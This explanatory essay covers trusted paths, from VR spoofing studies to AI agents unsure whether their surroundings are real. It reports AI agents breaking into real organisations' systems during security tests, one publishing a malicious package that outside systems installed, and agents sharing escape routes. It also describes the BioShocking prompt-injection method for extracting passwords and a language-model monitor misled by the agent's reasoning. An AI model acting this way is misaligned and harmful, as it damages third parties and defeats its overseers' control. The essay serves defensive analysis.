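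Training and instructions also made a difference. OpenAI ran the tests without many of the safeguards in its public products. In a later evaluation with ChatGPT's production software and instructions, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell by more than a factor of 100 in some cases. That may not be enough for a large group of agents. If 10% of 1,200 agents would otherwise have attacked, a hundredfold reduction would still leave about one, and in July agents that found a way out shared it with the others.

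Monitoring might have limited the damage. OpenAI estimates that its current system for reading models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for. Staff would also have had to understand the alert. One OpenAI team had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the staff who handled an outage of the shared service in early July did not grasp its significance, and the tests resumed.

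## Telling a real system from a simulated one, 2019–2026

Passwords and other credentials let a system check who is using it. Users sometimes also need to check that the system is genuine, because a program that displays a convincing copy of a login screen can collect the passwords typed into it. The defence is a trusted path, a channel through which users can be sure they are dealing with the real system.

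### Keys that no program can intercept

Windows can require people to press Ctrl+Alt+Delete before they sign in. Microsoft's *Interactive logon* explains that this protects against malware an attacker might install to imitate the standard sign-in box and capture passwords. Ordinary programs cannot intercept this key combination, so it always reaches Windows. Windows then hides everything else on the screen, including even a perfect copy of the sign-in box, and shows the genuine one.

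This works only if people press the keys. A fake login screen that shows a password box without asking for them will still fool anyone who doesn't notice the missing step. Linux has a similar Secure Attention Key, which closes any program that might be posing as the login screen. The Linux documentation, quoted in Kicksecure's *Login Spoofing*, warns that someone has to teach users to press it.

On an ordinary computer, the user can look for clues elsewhere on the screen or in the room. A virtual reality headset replaces everything the wearer sees, usually with the output of one program, so a malicious program can falsify every visible clue. In the terms of Habitat's designers, whoever controls the infrastructure level decides what exists at the percipient level.

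### The human joystick

Headsets that let people walk around need to keep them from hitting the walls. The user traces the edge of the free floor with a controller, and the software shows a translucent barrier whenever they get close to it. Casey, Baggili and Yarramreddy (2019) found in *Immersive Virtual Reality Attacks and the Human Joystick* that SteamVR, the software behind the HTC Vive headset, kept this boundary in an unencrypted file and did not check whether anyone had altered it. An attacker who could already run programs on the user's computer could remove the barrier or shift the virtual scene relative to the room.

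The "human joystick" attack slides the virtual scene across the room too slowly for a player wearing a VR headset to notice, so a player who wants to stay in the middle of the scene has to keep stepping to follow it.

Casey and colleagues tried this on 64 people who thought they had come only to play games. Each person first played at least one round with the scene still, so the researchers could confirm that the player would not normally reach the target. They then moved the scene forward 1.9 metres at 1 centimetre a second. Players counted as reaching the target if they came within 20 centimetres of its centre.

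| | Reached the target | Did not reach it |
|---|---|---|
| **Noticed nothing** | 56 | 6 |
| **Noticed the attack** | 1 | 1 |

Only 3% noticed. Thirteen players found out where they were by walking into a wall. At that speed, the scene reached the edge of the target in 170 seconds and its centre in 190. Players arrived after 182 seconds on average, so they were following the scene closely.

The attack's success depended on the game. It worked on 51 of 54 people in the four games that gave players a reason to stay in one spot, and on 5 of 10 in the fifth, which people could play without moving around.

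Casey and colleagues also suggest that experience with virtual reality offers no protection, because experienced players reached the target in 183.0 seconds and newcomers in 181.6. This is weak evidence because the speed of the scene determined how long the walk took, so anyone who followed it would have arrived at about the same time. The comparison also leaves out the people who did not follow.

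The proposed defences are mostly ordinary access control. They include encrypting the boundary file, letting only the service that created the file change it, and accepting only signed programs that the user has approved. These would make the attack harder to launch but would not help a wearer notice that the scene was moving.

### A false headset

Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Inception Attacks*, imitated the headset's whole interface. Their attack on Meta's Quest headsets needs developer mode, a setting that lets people install programs from outside the official store and that millions of users have reportedly turned on. An attacker on the same wireless network can then request access, and the user sees only a vague question about allowing debugging. If the user agrees, the attack goes as follows:

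1. The attacker looks up which background and apps the headset uses, and builds an app that imitates its home screen.
2. A hidden script waits for the user to leave some other app, then opens the imitation in place of the real home screen.
3. The user opens apps from the imitation. Some are genuine, and others are copies that can record or change whatever passes through them.

In one demonstration, the user asked a bank to send $1, but the false browser requested a transfer of $5 and showed $1 on the confirmation page. Encryption did not prevent this, because the false browser was one end of the encrypted connection.

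Yang and colleagues tested the imitation on 27 people. Each tried some apps and then filled in a form that asked for their university ID, once on the real system and once inside the imitation. All 27 entered their ID in the fake browser. Only one, who used virtual reality every day, voiced suspicion before the researchers explained the attack. Afterwards, 14 recalled differences, such as a shorter pointer or a missing list of recent apps, but 13 of them had taken these for normal glitches.

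In a second study, 12 people each talked with an interviewer in the social app VRChat while an attacker controlled the interviewer's connection. Halfway through, the attacker replaced the interviewer's live voice with recordings. Two became suspicious, both among the four who knew the interviewer well. One of them had asked the interviewer to clarify a question and got no answer.

Both samples were small and came from one university. The participants in the first study also wore a borrowed headset, so they had no familiar home screen to compare with the copy. The one participant who was suspicious said they would probably have investigated if they had not been in a study.

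The Quest already had something close to a trusted path. With developer mode off, an ordinary app could not intercept the controller's home button, so pressing it always brought back the real home screen. An attacker would have to draw a fake "exit" button inside an app and hope the wearer used it instead. If developer mode was on, the attacker's script could also intercept the home button, leaving the wearer without a reliable way to exit.

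Yang and colleagues recommend restricting developer mode, which Apple's Vision Pro does not offer. They also suggest stricter app store checks, certificates for apps, an alarm when the real home screen repeatedly opens and immediately closes, and regular restarts, which stop the imitation until something triggers it again. They did not test these defences. A permanent sign showing which program is in control might also help, but designers avoid such signs because they spoil the illusion.

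In 2019, Casey and colleagues suspected that an intruder could secretly join a private virtual reality room. Vondráček, Baggili and colleagues later carried out such an attack through a social app and showed that it could spread from user to user like a worm (*Rise of the Metaverse's Immersive Virtual Reality Malware*, 2023).

### A web page that posed as a game

An AI agent gets information about its surroundings only through the text and images that software gives it, so it has no equivalent of a suspicious headset wearer's option to take the headset off.

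In 2026, the security company LayerX described an attack on AI browser agents. The attack is called BioShocking, after a video game whose hero is brainwashed into accepting a false reality. A user asks the agent to solve a puzzle on a web page. The puzzle rewards wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5, so the agent learns that normal rules do not apply. The last step sends the agent to a page that redirects to the user's private code repository, where the agent copies a username and password and submits them as its answer.

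LayerX reports that this worked on all six products it tried, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's extension for Chrome. OpenAI fixed the problem. LayerX lists Anthropic's patch as failed and Perplexity's case as closed or ignored, and the other three companies did not respond.

The test shows that a web page could get these agents to hand over a password. It is weaker evidence for LayerX's explanation that the agents dropped their rules because they took the setting for fiction. LayerX does not say how many times it ran the test or describe a comparison page that gave the same final instruction without the game. Ordinary prompt injection without a fictional setting also gets agents to leak passwords.

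LayerX recommends that agents ask before reading anything behind a login and flag pages that say the usual rules do not apply. The rule Trail of Bits proposed would also have stopped this attack, because an agent with the game page in its context could not have contacted the repository's site, however it interpreted the game.

### Real targets in a simulated exercise

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. It found three, and later a fourth. In each, a Claude model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a practice machine. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the instructions described the setting as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet reachable. The instructions also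 did not specify which machines were off limits.

All four models broke into real organisations' systems, but only two of them justified this by saying that their surroundings were simulated:

| Model | How it described its surroundings | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulated internet | Time ran out |
| An internal research model | A complete replica of the internet | It recognised a real company and stopped |
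| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | It lost access |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines set up for the exercise | It used up its allowance of tokens |

The Mythos 5 run worried Anthropic most. The model published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Early on, it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the date was 2026 and because it did not recognise the security certificates, which were genuine. When real security scanners installed the package, it described them as part of the exercise.

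In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had received false information. In September, it revised that judgement, saying it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. It now found that the models had shown biased reasoning, interpreting the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had pursued the task recklessly. It found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the exercise.

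To test for bias, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence separately and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as real, whereas the original model had clearly labelled only 1% as real during the incident. This gap somewhat overstates the bias, because the copies had to answer the question directly, while the original model did not address it in 27% of cases.

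Other experiments restarted a model from a saved point in the record with some of the text changed. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 just before it committed to publishing the package. Stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model said it was real from about 11% to 88%, but the model still went ahead in about 45% of replays, the same as without that evidence. When the researchers added a line stating outright that this was a live machine on the public internet, the model never continued by the same route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

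Opus 4.7 already knew that its target was real. For that model, evidence about permission made the difference:

| Text added to the record | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted on the company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly always only reading |
| A note to the model forbidding access | 0% |

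Anthropic found no single cause. It suggests that models may tend to call their surroundings simulated because much of their training takes place in simulations. It also now thinks it was a mistake to train Mythos 5 without some exercises that rewarded the model for stopping when a task was impossible.

Others put more weight on the open internet connection. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, argued that long-established security practice still determines how such cases turn out. Anthropic agrees that isolating the tests from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. But in a separate case reported by the UK's AI Security Institute, testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and it still took unauthorised actions (mentioned briefly in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

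### Should an agent's rules depend on what is real?

A person can take off a headset and get evidence that the software does not control. Hardly anyone in the headset studies benefited from this, because people check only if they have a reason to. An agent can also investigate. The internal research model spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether its internet was real, but the results came through the same channel as its other inputs, and it drew the wrong conclusion.

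Designers could add a second channel, such as having the software that runs the agent test whether outside addresses are reachable and give the agent a digitally signed report. The case for such statements is that the right action often depends on the setting. Breaking into a machine is the purpose of a security test if it is a practice machine, but a crime if it belongs to a stranger. Clear statements also changed what the models did. When researchers inserted a sentence into the internal research model's reasoning saying that the target was real, it backed off in every replay from the point where it had originally stopped, compared with 5.5% of replays without the sentence.

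However, a signature shows who made a statement, not whether it is true. The false claim about internet access came from the models' instructions, so a signature would only have made it more convincing. A report based on a fresh measurement would be safer than a statement written in advance. Ordinary software would still have to check the report's signature and block forgeries, because the agent would read the report as text and cannot reliably tell it from an imitation.

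Attackers have more to gain from forging the claim "this is only a game" than "this is real". A cautious design would therefore require proof only for claims that relax the rules and otherwise treat the setting as real, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. This creates a problem for testers. Proving to an agent that it is in a test prevents them from learning how it behaves when it believes its surroundings are real. But without that proof, a well-behaved agent will refuse to attack the practice machines, so they cannot measure its skill.

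The alternative is a rule that does not depend on whether the system is real, such as "act only on the machines in this list". The rule applies equally inside and outside a test, so the agent does not have to work out which it is in. The Opus 4.7 replays support this approach, since a notice about permission restrained the model but proof that the business was real did not. Ordinary software can also enforce such a list, but not a rule like "do no harm if this is real".

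A written rule alone does not reliably keep a model within its limits. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic also built simulated exercises whose only solution lay outside the stated limits. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than in normal use, because the program running the exercises tried to provoke bad behaviour. The two newer models caused such harm only after correctly saying that the setting was simulated.

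Enforcement should also not depend on the agent's own account of its surroundings. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself a language model, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning, because the references to a simulation led the monitor to classify the actions as allowed. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed.

A list enforced by software can still be wrong, because whoever writes it can make the same kind of mistake as the people who left the internet connection open. Anthropic therefore also wants its models to behave properly when the other protections fail.
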